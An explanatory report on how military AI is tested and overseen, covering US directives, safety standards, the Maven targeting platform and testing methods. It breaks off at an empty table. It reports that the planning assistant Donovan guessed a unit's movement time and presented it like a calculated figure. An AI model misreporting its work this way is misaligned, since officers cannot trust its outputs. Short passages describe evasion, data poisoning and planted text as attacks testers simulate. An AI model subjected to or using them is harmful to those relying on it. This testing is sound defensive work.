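# Testing and oversight of military AI: what governments, companies and experts say should be required

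## What does it mean to test military AI?

Testing military AI means running an AI system under set conditions, measuring what it does and judging whether it performs well enough for its intended military use. The systems range from software that picks out vehicles in satellite images to chatbots that draft orders and drones that steer themselves to a target. Governments, the companies that build these systems and outside experts disagree about how much testing each system needs, who should do it and how much must be done before soldiers use it.

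Much of the procedure for testing military AI is similar to that for trucks or radios, but the results are a weaker guide to situations that weren't tested. After a few hundred stops on a test track, an engineer can infer a good deal about how a truck will brake on other roads, because the engineer understands brakes. Much recent military AI relies on machine learning, in which a model derives its rules from many examples instead of developers writing them. Those rules end up spread over millions or billions of numerical settings with no plain meaning. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. (Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War.) The components' outputs are hard to predict, can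 change with a small change in the input, and depend in complicated ways on the training data. Testers can therefore only run a sample of cases and use it to infer how the system will behave in the rest.

### Three kinds of system

A decision-support system recommends or ranks options, such as targets, and leaves the decision to a person. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, a platform from the US company Palantir. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, Maven began in 2017 and automatically detects and identifies objects in images and video so that analysts can turn to unusual activity in near real time. The US military relied on it heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an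 Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, inside Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer told a conference that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

The most obvious failure is a wrong target. Image-recognition software can label a bus as a missile launcher, and it can also miss a real launcher. Testers measure these errors separately. Precision is the share of the system's positive identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of real launchers that it finds. Suppose, for illustration, that a list of 1,000 targets has a precision of 95 per cent. Fifty entries are then wrong, and unless a person catches the mistakes, any civilians at those locations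 could be attacked. Low recall harms the troops that the missed launchers fire at. A system can also identify a building correctly but rely on information from before families moved in.

Civilian harm is hard to trace back to software. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported that a deadly strike on a school in Iran had raised doubts about the Pentagon's AI targeting plans, but the strike alone does not show that an algorithm chose the school. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, examined the early use of Maven in Somalia. Civilian harm rose when the United States introduced AI into its targeting there, and Shabibi found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The rise could have other causes, such as more strikes or looser rules for them. The finding therefore casts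 doubt on the hope that AI spares civilians, but it is weaker evidence that software caused any deaths.

A general-purpose model is a large AI model, usually a language model, built for many tasks rather than one military function. Staff officers use such models for planning and paperwork. According to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, a military edition of ChatGPT supports unclassified planning, policy and logistics documents and can serve more than three million personnel. The Modern War Institute at West Point has described a case in which officers talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while software transcribed them. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a correctly formatted first draft of a brigade operations order.

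Donovan, a planning assistant from the company Scale AI, did less well in war games at the US Army War College. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Donovan could not calculate a unit's movement time and instead guessed from its data. Such a guess looks just like a calculated number. In July, Donovan, running OpenAI's model GPT-4o, gave a team a plan that ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw thirty minutes into the game, but one of them deferred to the tool anyway. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) quotes the player as saying, "The machine said it was okay," and reports that the team nearly lost the game as a result.

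Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal, and GPT-4o is far behind current models, so the arithmetic failures may be weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. The player's deference is still relevant, because people have more reason to stop checking a tool that is right more often. Deferring to the tool lost the player some time in a game, but in a war it could leave soldiers without fuel or ammunition.

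US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, covers both these and semi-autonomous weapons, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). A simple example is a drone that attacks radars. Its operator assigns it an area and launches it. The drone circles until it detects a signal that matches the air-defence radars in its library, then dives on the source. Israel's Harpy has worked roughly this way for decades. The United States now wants many more uncrewed systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans a single headquarters for its scattered drone efforts,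 with an initial capability by 1 October 2027.

Nobody checks the radar-hunting drone's choice once it has begun its search. It is most likely to fail in conditions its developers did not foresee, such as when it meets a civilian weather radar with a similar signal, or an ally's battery that is missing from the library. Where the drone relies on machine learning, testers often cannot see inside the component that makes the choice. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists such "black box" components as a reason performance in untested scenarios remains unknown. It also states that when a system acts physically without human control, the burden of safety moves from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

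Enemies will try to make military AI fail. An enemy could waste the drone by placing a decoy transmitter in an empty field, or draw its attack toward a hospital by placing one beside the building. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) defines evasion as attempts to deceive an AI system into producing inaccurate results, and data poisoning as tampering with the data that developers use to train or test it. Maven is vulnerable to the same attacks, since an enemy can disguise a launcher as a bus. An enemy can also mislead a language model by planting false text in the documents it processes.

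### The vocabulary of testing

Test and evaluation is the umbrella term. Testing produces measurements, and in evaluation people use them to judge whether the system is good enough for its intended use.

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that it does what the armed force needs, in the most realistic environment that testers can arrange. Suppose the specification for the drone requires it to recognise nine out of ten listed radars at 20 kilometres. Engineers can verify that on a test range. The drone may still fail validation because real crews switch their radars off after a few seconds, which the specification did not take into account.

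In developmental testing, the developer or the programme office looks for faults and checks the system against its specification. In operational testing, typical users run the system in realistic conditions, including enemy interference, to see whether it can carry out its mission. Good results in developmental testing don't guarantee good results in operational testing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, warned that a system's technical measures may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

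Assurance is all the evidence and argument that a system is safe and reliable enough for a stated use. Test results are a large part of it, along with design reviews, limits on where commanders may use the system, and monitoring. Kane and Chaudhry report that President Trump, in a June 2026 memorandum, described the aim of assurance as AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and that follows law and policy. The stated use matters because evidence that a language model formats orders correctly is no reason to trust the movement times it gives.

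In a legal weapons review, a state checks whether international law would forbid the use of a weapon it is considering adopting. Lawyers conduct the review, but they depend on testers. To judge whether the drone distinguishes military radars from civilian ones, they need to know how often it does so and under what conditions.

### From purchase to update

The table follows the radar-hunting drone through its life. Assurance has no row because evidence for it builds up at every stage.

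| Stage | Main work | A question about the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement and purchase | Commanders state a need; the programme office writes a specification and a contract | Which radars must it find, and what error rate is tolerable? |
| Development | Contractor testing and developmental testing, mostly for verification | Does it recognise the listed radars in simulation and on a range? |
| Before adoption | Legal weapons review | Can troops use it lawfully near civilian transmitters? |
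| Before wide fielding | Operational testing, mostly for validation | Can an ordinary unit destroy a battery whose crew uses decoys? |
| Use | Monitoring and post-acceptance testing | Does it make more errors in a new region? |
| Update | Regression testing, plus new developmental or operational tests after a large change | Does the new signal library still cover the old radars? |

Real programmes are less orderly. Decisions in the first row determine much of what testers can do later. Under the 2024 manual, the programme manager has to secure testers' access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, which is difficult if the contract leaves those with the vendor. GAO has urged the Pentagon to involve testers from the acquisition strategy onwards and to test repeatedly, with comments from users. GAO noted that, as of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon-testing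 policies by the end of the year. The start of the process is also changing, and the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates the replacement of the Pentagon's old requirements process to January 2026.

Updates to AI need more attention than updates to most equipment, because retraining can improve a model on one kind of image and make it worse on another. Regression testing repeats earlier tests with known results to check whether a change has broken anything. Under the manual, the programme manager must also set criteria for when a fielded system goes back to operational testing. Testers must help to detect data drift, which happens when real inputs gradually become different from the data the model was trained on.

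General-purpose models fit this scheme badly. Their makers may release a new version every few months, and the Department of Defense has left generative AI, which includes these models, out of the manual until test procedures for it mature. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies for a system that would continuously assess new models. According to the journalist Michael Peck, the office wanted the system to simulate damaged networks, mount automated attacks on the model, and measure whether people and AI together do better than either alone.

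### Who wants what

Commanders want tools that help them now. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at the conference Harper covered that "everybody wants this" after seeing its power. Commanders also answer for what happens when a tool fails in battle, so the same officer may want tools bought quickly but used cautiously.

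Programme offices run the purchase and answer for its cost and schedule. They have good reason to find faults early, when repairs are cheap, but some temptation to avoid looking for them later, which is partly why independent testers exist. In the United States these include the Army Test and Evaluation Command and its counterparts in the other services. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office), oversees operational testing independently of the programmes tested. Testers want realistic conditions, time, and data that the developer has never seen. The manual requires them to hold back an independent set of test data, because a model can score well on familiar examples without learning anything that applies to new ones.

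Vendors want sales and want to know what their customers need. Commercial incentives favour products for the widest possible market, and Wilcox and Pfaff complain that soldiers therefore get the same models that high-school students use for their reports. They also blame the Pentagon, because the programme that paid for Donovan licences could not pay for further development, so the faults that the war gamers found were not fixed.

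Legislators control funding and write the statutes that no defence secretary can waive. They want evidence that the systems they fund work, and a Senate committee report prompted GAO's 2026 review of responsible AI in the Pentagon. Humanitarian bodies want fewer civilians killed and injured, and the International Committee of the Red Cross also wants binding international limits on autonomous weapons. Such organisations seldom see test data. Groups like Airwars instead count the people strikes have killed.

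### How much testing before use?

People in this debate disagree about what has to happen before soldiers get a system and what can wait until afterwards. Hardly anyone wants to field systems without any tests, or to keep testing until no doubt remains.

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He named test and evaluation among the areas in which the Pentagon must remove "blockers", and he asked for the latest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. There is a serious argument for speed, because a model that spends two years in testing is two years old when it arrives, and an enemy who fielded a rival sooner has already been learning from it. Troops who wait for a new tool must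 keep fighting with older software and tired analysts, who also make mistakes. Hegseth's strategy also treats use as a form of testing, in which operators try a system, report back within days and receive a better version.

Kane and Chaudhry agree with removing many of the old barriers to adoption. But they fear that the Pentagon will field models whose failure modes nobody has identified, because it has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now buys so quickly. They think this would undermine adoption, since operators learn to distrust such models and work around them. The Pentagon made a similar argument in 2022, when it presented responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and speed adoption. The evidence that operators respond this way is mixed. Maven's user base doubled during a war, and the player in the War College game trusted Donovan too much.

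Others doubt that speed brings the advantage its advocates expect. Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. The war with Iran had no conclusive outcome nearly nine months and many thousands of strikes after it began. Fast targeting was evidently not enough to win, though US forces might have fared worse without it.

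How much testing a system needs before use depends on how much harm a failure could do and whether anyone could still correct it. An officer who spots a wrong figure in a draft order can cross it out, so trying out a language model on such drafts carries little risk. Nobody can review the radar-hunting drone's choice of target after it dives, so if an armed force relies on early use to find the drone's faults, it will discover some of them only after the drone has killed the wrong people.

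## What decides how much testing and oversight a system needs?

Officials sort military AI first by how much harm a failure could do and whether anyone could still prevent that harm. They also consider how much the system does by itself, whether it attacks equipment or people, how far it differs from systems they have already approved, and how urgently troops need it. The United States has used three such sorting schemes. Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by autonomy and purpose. The safety standard MIL-STD-882 sorts software by its control over dangerous hardware. A 2024 White House framework sorted uses of AI by their consequences until President Trump rescinded it in June 2026.

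### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, issued the Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09*, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A 2017 change only updated titles and references. A fuller revision in January 2023 mostly clarified the text, but also added a flowchart and a working group to help programme offices find out whether their weapon needs special approval. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office led the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive prohibits no particular weapon, the trade publication Breaking Defense reported.

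The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue another update and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and the January 2023 text is the latest version publicly known to have taken effect. The memorandum gave little indication of what should change. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major shift in policy on autonomous warfare. Horowitz was less worried, telling the news outlet NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys.

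The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) divides weapons mainly by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though it may find and track candidates, choose when to fire and steer itself to impact. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

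Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends largely on what counts as a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank does not. The radar-hunting drone is autonomous because its operator chose some types of radar and a search area instead of a particular radar. A missile that locks on after launch is semi-autonomous if troops use tactics that make it likely that only targets an operator picked will be in its view. The same missile would be working as an autonomous weapon if troops fired it into a valley to attack whatever tank it found there.

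The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts several uses from this requirement, and it does not cover some systems at all, including cyber weapons, mines and unarmed vehicles.

| Example | How the directive treats it | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on one tank an operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
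| A ship's gun that selects and shoots down incoming missiles while its crew can stop it | Operator-supervised local defence against equipment | No |
| The same gun, set to fire at approaching people | Operator-supervised, but aimed at people | Yes |
| A jammer that selects and disables hostile drones | Autonomous, but non-lethal and without physical impact | No |
| The radar-hunting drone | Autonomous | Yes |
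| Stand-alone software that ranks targets for an officer | Not a weapon system | Outside the directive |

The exemption for local defence covers bases with people in them, crewed ships and vehicles, and uncrewed vehicles on operations. It makes sense because a crew under attack from a salvo of missiles may have only seconds to react, and the crew knows where the gun is and roughly what it will shoot at. The exemption applies only where the weapon selects "materiel", meaning equipment. This limit protects people less than it may appear to, because an attacking aircraft counts as equipment even though it has a pilot in it. The directive also allows autonomous weapons that select people as targets, if the senior officials approve them.

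Programme offices also have some influence over whether those officials review a weapon. The directive requires a written record that an exemption applies, before formal development and again before fielding, but the three officials don't have to sign it. The working group advises on doubtful cases when a service asks. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exempt purpose.

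### What the reviews and tests must establish

In the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a preliminary legal review and a test plan rigorous enough for the possible consequences of a mistaken attack. The severity of possible harm therefore affects how thorough testing must be, but not who must approve the system, which depends on its autonomy and purpose.

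In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the officials look for results instead of plans. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need training, lawyers must have finished their review, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the way troops use the weapon. Fielding means any operational use, so a prototype used in operations also needs the review.

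A modified version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. For the radar-hunting drone, adding a few signals to the library would probably not require new reviews, but adding a new image classifier for attacking missile launchers surely would. Retraining an existing classifier on images from another region is a harder case, because it could change the drone's behaviour a lot without adding a new function, and the directive has no measure of what is substantial.

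The exemptions remove the senior review but leave the testing rules in place. All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under the directive must go through verification, validation, developmental testing and operational testing, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them or whether the operational test office oversees the programme. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and for weaknesses to cyberattack. After a software change, they must check that it has not degraded critical safety features. They must also test each new "operating state" separately. The drone has at least three such states: searching, tracking and diving. If an update let it go straight from searching to diving, the operational test office could require a new operational test of the whole system.

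These rules don't set an acceptable error rate. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as anticipated and that failures are rare and limited enough. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job, and adds that this does not mean never engaging a target. A single error rate would be hard to justify for weapons as different as a jammer and a cruise missile. But without one, the officials have wide discretion, and outsiders cannot see how they use it. DefenseScoop (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review.

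### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". An operator could meet this requirement with the radar-hunting drone by choosing the area, the time limit and the list of radars before launch, without then choosing the target. The drone would still have to be designed to keep the attack within the time and area the commander intended, and to break off or get further instructions if it could not.

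US policy does not require a "human in the loop", which usually means that a person approves each attack, although people often say it does. Before the policy was revised in 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase never appears in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text does not contain it either, and defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without a person's approval each time.

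Pentagon officials have added to the confusion. In June 2026 one told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The official may have meant that a person always launches the weapon and answers for the result, which is a much weaker assurance than most people would take from the phrase.

Flexible wording is practical because no single rule would suit both a ship's crew, who cannot approve every shot at twenty incoming missiles, and an officer planning a strike for the next morning, who has time to examine each target. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists the American phrase alongside similar language from other governments, including Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO principle that calls for appropriate judgment and care. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons,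 called the American directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The vague wording also makes testing harder, because testers cannot measure whether judgment is appropriate until somebody defines it in specific terms, such as how many seconds an operator has to cancel an attack and how much of the target the operator can see.

### When urgency shortens the process

The deputy defense secretary can waive the directive's two senior reviews for "urgent military need" at the request of any of the senior officials who conduct them. The directive still requires testing and a legal review, but no one at that level has to confirm that the tests were good enough before troops use the weapon. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

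A newer policy, issued in October 2026, makes urgency a routine consideration by ordering faster approval of systems that jam or shoot down drones, many of which would come under the directive's exemptions anyway. According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a reposted official release, officials must now treat delay as an operational risk. They should reuse earlier approvals and test data for comparable decisions, and they may give temporary or conditional approval when testing supports a judgment that the risk is low or manageable. Anyone who refuses a request must document the reason and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If an official does not act within 30 days, the request goes to the defense secretary's office. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that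 Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

Counting delay as a risk makes sense for this kind of weapon, because a base without a working jammer is exposed to drones for as long as the review takes. Older review processes left out that danger and recorded only the risk of a bad system. The new policy may overcorrect, because officials who have to justify every refusal have a reason to approve doubtful cases.

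Under the October order, a military service that has already checked a weapon's safety in one configuration and role has to check it again only if a "material change" creates a new risk. This avoids repeat reviews of a jammer that ten bases use in the same way. But when a system's machine-learning classifier is retrained, someone has to find out whether the retraining created a new risk before they can tell whether a new review is required, and that usually takes some testing.

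### Rating software by severity and control

The directive refers engineers to MIL-STD-882E for system safety. This is the fifth revision of a general Pentagon standard for finding and controlling hazards in equipment, issued in 2012 and amended in 2023. For most hardware, engineers assess risk by combining how severe an accident would be with how likely it is. Past failures are a poor guide to how often a particular software function will fail, so for software, engineers combine severity with how much control the software has.

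Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic, and any accident that could kill someone is catastrophic. The software's control runs from category 5, in which it has no effect on safety, to category 1, in which it controls hazardous equipment and nobody can intervene in time. Severity and control together determine a criticality index from 1 to 5, with 1 the most serious. Each index number has a level of rigour, a set of analyses and tests that the programme must carry out.

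For example, a classifier might look for missile launchers in drone video. At first it draws a box around a suspected launcher on a screen, and an officer compares the box with other evidence and decides whether to strike. Later, engineers install the same model in an attack drone, which dives whenever the model's confidence passes a set threshold. The severity is catastrophic in both cases, because the worst error is to mistake a bus for a launcher and kill the passengers, and only the control category changes.

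| Use of the classifier | Control category | Index | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer weighs its label with other evidence | 4 | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| The officer's decision depends critically on its label, with several independent safeguards | 3 | 2 | As above, plus analysis of the detailed design |
| The drone attacks by itself, but an independent safeguard has time to stop it | 2 | 1 | As above, plus analysis of the code |
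| The drone attacks by itself and nothing can stop it in time | 1 | 1 | The same |

Without the officer, the index therefore moves from 3 to 1. This changes the engineers' workload and also raises the risk that the programme must record if it skips the required work, from medium to high. A more senior official must accept a high risk. When the error could kill, a chance to stop the drone doesn't change the index, because categories 1 and 2 both lead to index 1. In this respect the standard is stricter than Directive 3000.09, under which supervision can help to exempt a weapon from senior review.

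The advisory use gets a lower rating because the officer is assumed to catch the classifier's mistakes. That assumption can fail, as it did when the War College player accepted Donovan's faulty plan despite being responsible for checking it. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 suggested targets are wrong. An officer who catches 40 of them leaves ten wrong strikes, but one who catches only five leaves 45, which is hardly better than letting the drone attack by itself. The classifier gets an index of 3 in both cases, because engineers assign the category based on how the system is supposed to work.

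Engineers can partly answer this objection within the standard. Category 3 requires independent safeguards, and an officer who sees only the classifier's own box and confidence score is hardly independent of it. A cautious engineer could refuse to count that officer as a safeguard and rate the software as if it fired by itself. The programme could then get a lower rating by testing the officers and classifier together, planting known errors among the targets and measuring how many the officers catch. This would slow the approval of advisory tools, including some that would have made fewer mistakes than tired analysts working without them. The delay seems reasonable where the advice leads directly to a strike, but not for a tool that sorts maintenance requests.

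The top of the scale also works less well for machine learning. The extra work that index 1 requires is code analysis, which can reveal a faulty rule in ordinary software. A classifier's learned rules are not in its code, so an engineer could read every line and still not know whether the classifier will mistake a bus for a launcher. For such systems, a higher rating may produce more paperwork but little more knowledge, unless the programme spends the effort on more varied tests.

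### The 2024 framework

The Biden administration's October 2024 *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* took another approach. It applied to the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and it classified AI by how an agency used it, regardless of the hardware. It banned some uses, such as removing a person from actions critical to a presidential decision to launch nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and with trained people overseeing the system.

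The tier below the prohibitions covered "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger safety, human rights or national security. One example was identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military action. Agencies had to assess the risks of a high-impact use, test the system in realistic conditions, have someone independent evaluate it, and train operators not to rely on it too much. Senior AI officials could waive these requirements.

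This scheme could cover the advisory classifier. If an officer's decision to strike rested mainly on the classifier's label, the use was high-impact even though the software controlled no weapon. The phrase "principal basis" was the weak point, because a headquarters could always say that the label was one input among several, and the officer who relied on it most might be the least aware of doing so. Agencies also decided for themselves which of their uses were high-impact, often in secret.

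Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded both the Biden memorandum behind the framework and its "associated guidance". The White House said earlier administrations had slowed adoption with undue bureaucracy, and it ordered a replacement governance policy within 90 days. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum only pays lip service to constitutional rights. The memorandum still requires testing and accountability, but it omits the old list of military uses that need particular safeguards. The policies written under it will determine whether anything comparable survives.

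### Software that recommends targets

Decision-support systems are the largest gap in rules written for weapons. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it does not require senior review of a stand-alone platform that only recommends targets, even if many strikes follow from its recommendations. Other testing rules can still apply, including the Pentagon's 2024 manual. The directive counts pointing out potential targets to operators as a function of semi-autonomous weapons. A launcher classifier built into a missile system would therefore have to meet the directive's testing rules, while the same classifier on an analyst's computer might not have to.

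Testing only the weapon misses errors made in choosing the target. In the Iranian school strike, US forces hit a building that outdated data had reportedly labelled as a military facility, according to NOTUS. Whether or not software helped to choose the school, a missile that flies accurately to the wrong building passes its tests. Finding such a mistake requires testing the process that selected the target. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, notes that autonomous weapons have received much of the public attention but are only one category of military AI that may affect civilians.

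One remedy is to change the definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the June memorandum, proposes treating the kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Much of that sequence now runs on software. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan (2026) argues for a smaller change, updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. There is also no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

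The disagreement matters most for systems in which a person gives the final approval but software does nearly everything else. For example, a platform might identify a launcher, choose a drone to attack it and show an officer a single button to approve the attack. Under the current directive, this platform is at most semi-autonomous because the officer still controls the decision to select the target. Under a definition that covers the kill chain, reviewers could examine the identification, the choice of drone and the screen together, and check whether the officer has enough time and information to refuse.

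A broad definition would also cover the maps, translation tools, databases and image software used to draw up target lists, and developers update many of these every few weeks. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials could not review each update, and if they tried, the reviews would probably become a formality. A 2024 Senate bill took a lighter approach. According to the Office of Senator Welch's *The Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation AWARE Act One Pager* (2024), it would have required a yearly risk assessment for decision-support systems that directly support weapons or targeting, and a new assessment whenever the underlying AI model changed. That would have covered the classifier on the analyst's computer without requiring those officials to review every map and translation tool.

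## How is a military AI system tested before it is fielded?

The Pentagon tests an AI system in four stages. Testers examine the model by itself, then the people who work with it, then the model as part of a larger system, and finally the whole system as used by ordinary troops. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) publishes a framework for each stage.

| Part | What testers need | What they measure | What they produce | Usual failure |
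|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Labelled images that the developer has never seen | Precision and recall, in good conditions and bad | A record of where the model works and where it doesn't | The images are too much like the training data |
| People using it | Analysts, the real screen, and video with known answers | Errors, speed and workload of analyst and model together | Changes to the screen, the training or the permitted uses | Analysts accept wrong labels |
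| Integrated system | The drone's camera, processor and data links | Errors and delays along the whole chain | A list of faults to fix before field trials | Another component spoils the model's input or output |
| Operational testing | A typical unit, a mission and troops playing the enemy | Whether the unit succeeds, and what it hits by mistake | A report for the officials who decide on fielding | Too few trials, or too tame an enemy |

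The parts overlap in practice, and a fault that turns up in a field trial can send engineers back to the training data.

### Which documents bind

The frameworks are advisory, and so is the DoD's guidebook on developmental testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). It recommends measuring "calibrated trust", among other things, meaning that operators rely on a tool about as much as is warranted. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a review of weapons testing across the Pentagon by the congressional auditors at GAO, focuses on policies because programmes must follow them, whereas guidance is generally optional.

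The main binding document on AI is the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational testing and live-fire testing, which shows how well a system survives attack and destroys its targets. The manual applies to programmes on any purchasing route and supplements Instruction 5000.98, a general policy on operational testing. The operational test office can approve exceptions for the programmes it oversees. Developmental testing has a separate binding policy, Instruction 5000.89, but most of the detailed advice on AI at that stage is in the optional guidebook.

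The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples that people have labelled, such as images marked "launcher" or "bus". It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The manual therefore covers the launcher classifier, but if the drone carrying the classifier learned to dodge missiles through reinforcement learning in a simulator, the manual has no procedure for testing that ability. The general policy on operational testing still applies to the drone.

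Even the manual's binding text leaves many decisions to the people who write the test plan. For example, it requires them to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but sets no minimum score for any of them.

### Testing the model alone

The quality of this stage depends mostly on the images. Under the Department of Defense manual, developers train the model on a training set and tune it with a validation set. They share a test set with the testers so that both can check the same scores. Only the testers hold the independent test set, which can't contain any image from the other sets. It must include some conditions that were in the training data and some that weren't.

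The images also have to match the intended theatre. Suppose developers trained the classifier on launchers in a desert in summer, and the army wants to use it in the Baltic in winter. Snow covers the vehicle tracks, crews paint their launchers white, and the local buses are a different shape. A high score on desert images is then weak evidence that the classifier will work in the Baltic. The manual suggests measuring how similar the test images are to the training images and checking whether the test set includes combinations that occur in the field, such as snow with camouflage netting.

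Testers seldom have enough real images of an enemy's launchers in the weather conditions where the enemy operates, so the manual allows synthetic ones. These help testers cover rare conditions, but they can make scores misleading. For example, a classifier may do well on computer-generated launchers because their edges are unnaturally sharp. The manual requires test plans to identify which data are synthetic, and it would be sensible to report scores on real and synthetic data separately too.

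In a stress test, testers deliberately make the classifier's job harder with fog, blur, missing video frames or a launcher half hidden behind a barn. They can't try every combination of conditions. For example, weather, light, terrain, camouflage and camera angle, with four settings each, give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Combinatorial testing, one of the methods in the manual, looks for failures that conditions cause together. A well-chosen set of 16 combinations includes every pair of settings from two different conditions, but it can still miss a fault that appears only with snow, dusk and netting at once.

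Differential testing compares similar models. For example, testers run two launcher classifiers on the same video and look at the cases where they disagree, since at least one must be wrong. This saves a lot of labelling, but it doesn't catch mistakes that the models share. Fuzz testing feeds the software random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes or gives absurd answers.

In adversarial tests, testers attack the system as an enemy might. To test evasion, they might paint patterns on a launcher so that the classifier mistakes it for a lorry. To test data poisoning, they might add mislabelled pictures to the training data and see whether anyone notices. The manual requires live-fire testing to include both. It also requires interrogation, in which testers query the model to extract information an enemy could use. A classifier that passes these tests may still be vulnerable to attacks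 the testers didn't think of.

Testers have to rely mainly on running a model on test cases until engineers have dependable ways to predict its failures by inspecting it. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, says the aims of its research on interpretability, the science of making AI systems understandable to people, include methods that let personnel anticipate how a system might fail. Test results apply only to the particular trained model that was tested, because training a model twice on the same images can produce two models that behave differently.

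### Why most alarms can be false

A test set of perfectly realistic images can still mislead if it contains too many launchers. Suppose the drone films 1,000 objects, 20 military and 980 civilian. The classifier has a sensitivity (also called recall) of 95 per cent, so it raises an alarm for 95 per cent of the military objects. Its specificity is also 95 per cent, so it correctly ignores 95 per cent of the civilian ones.

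| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
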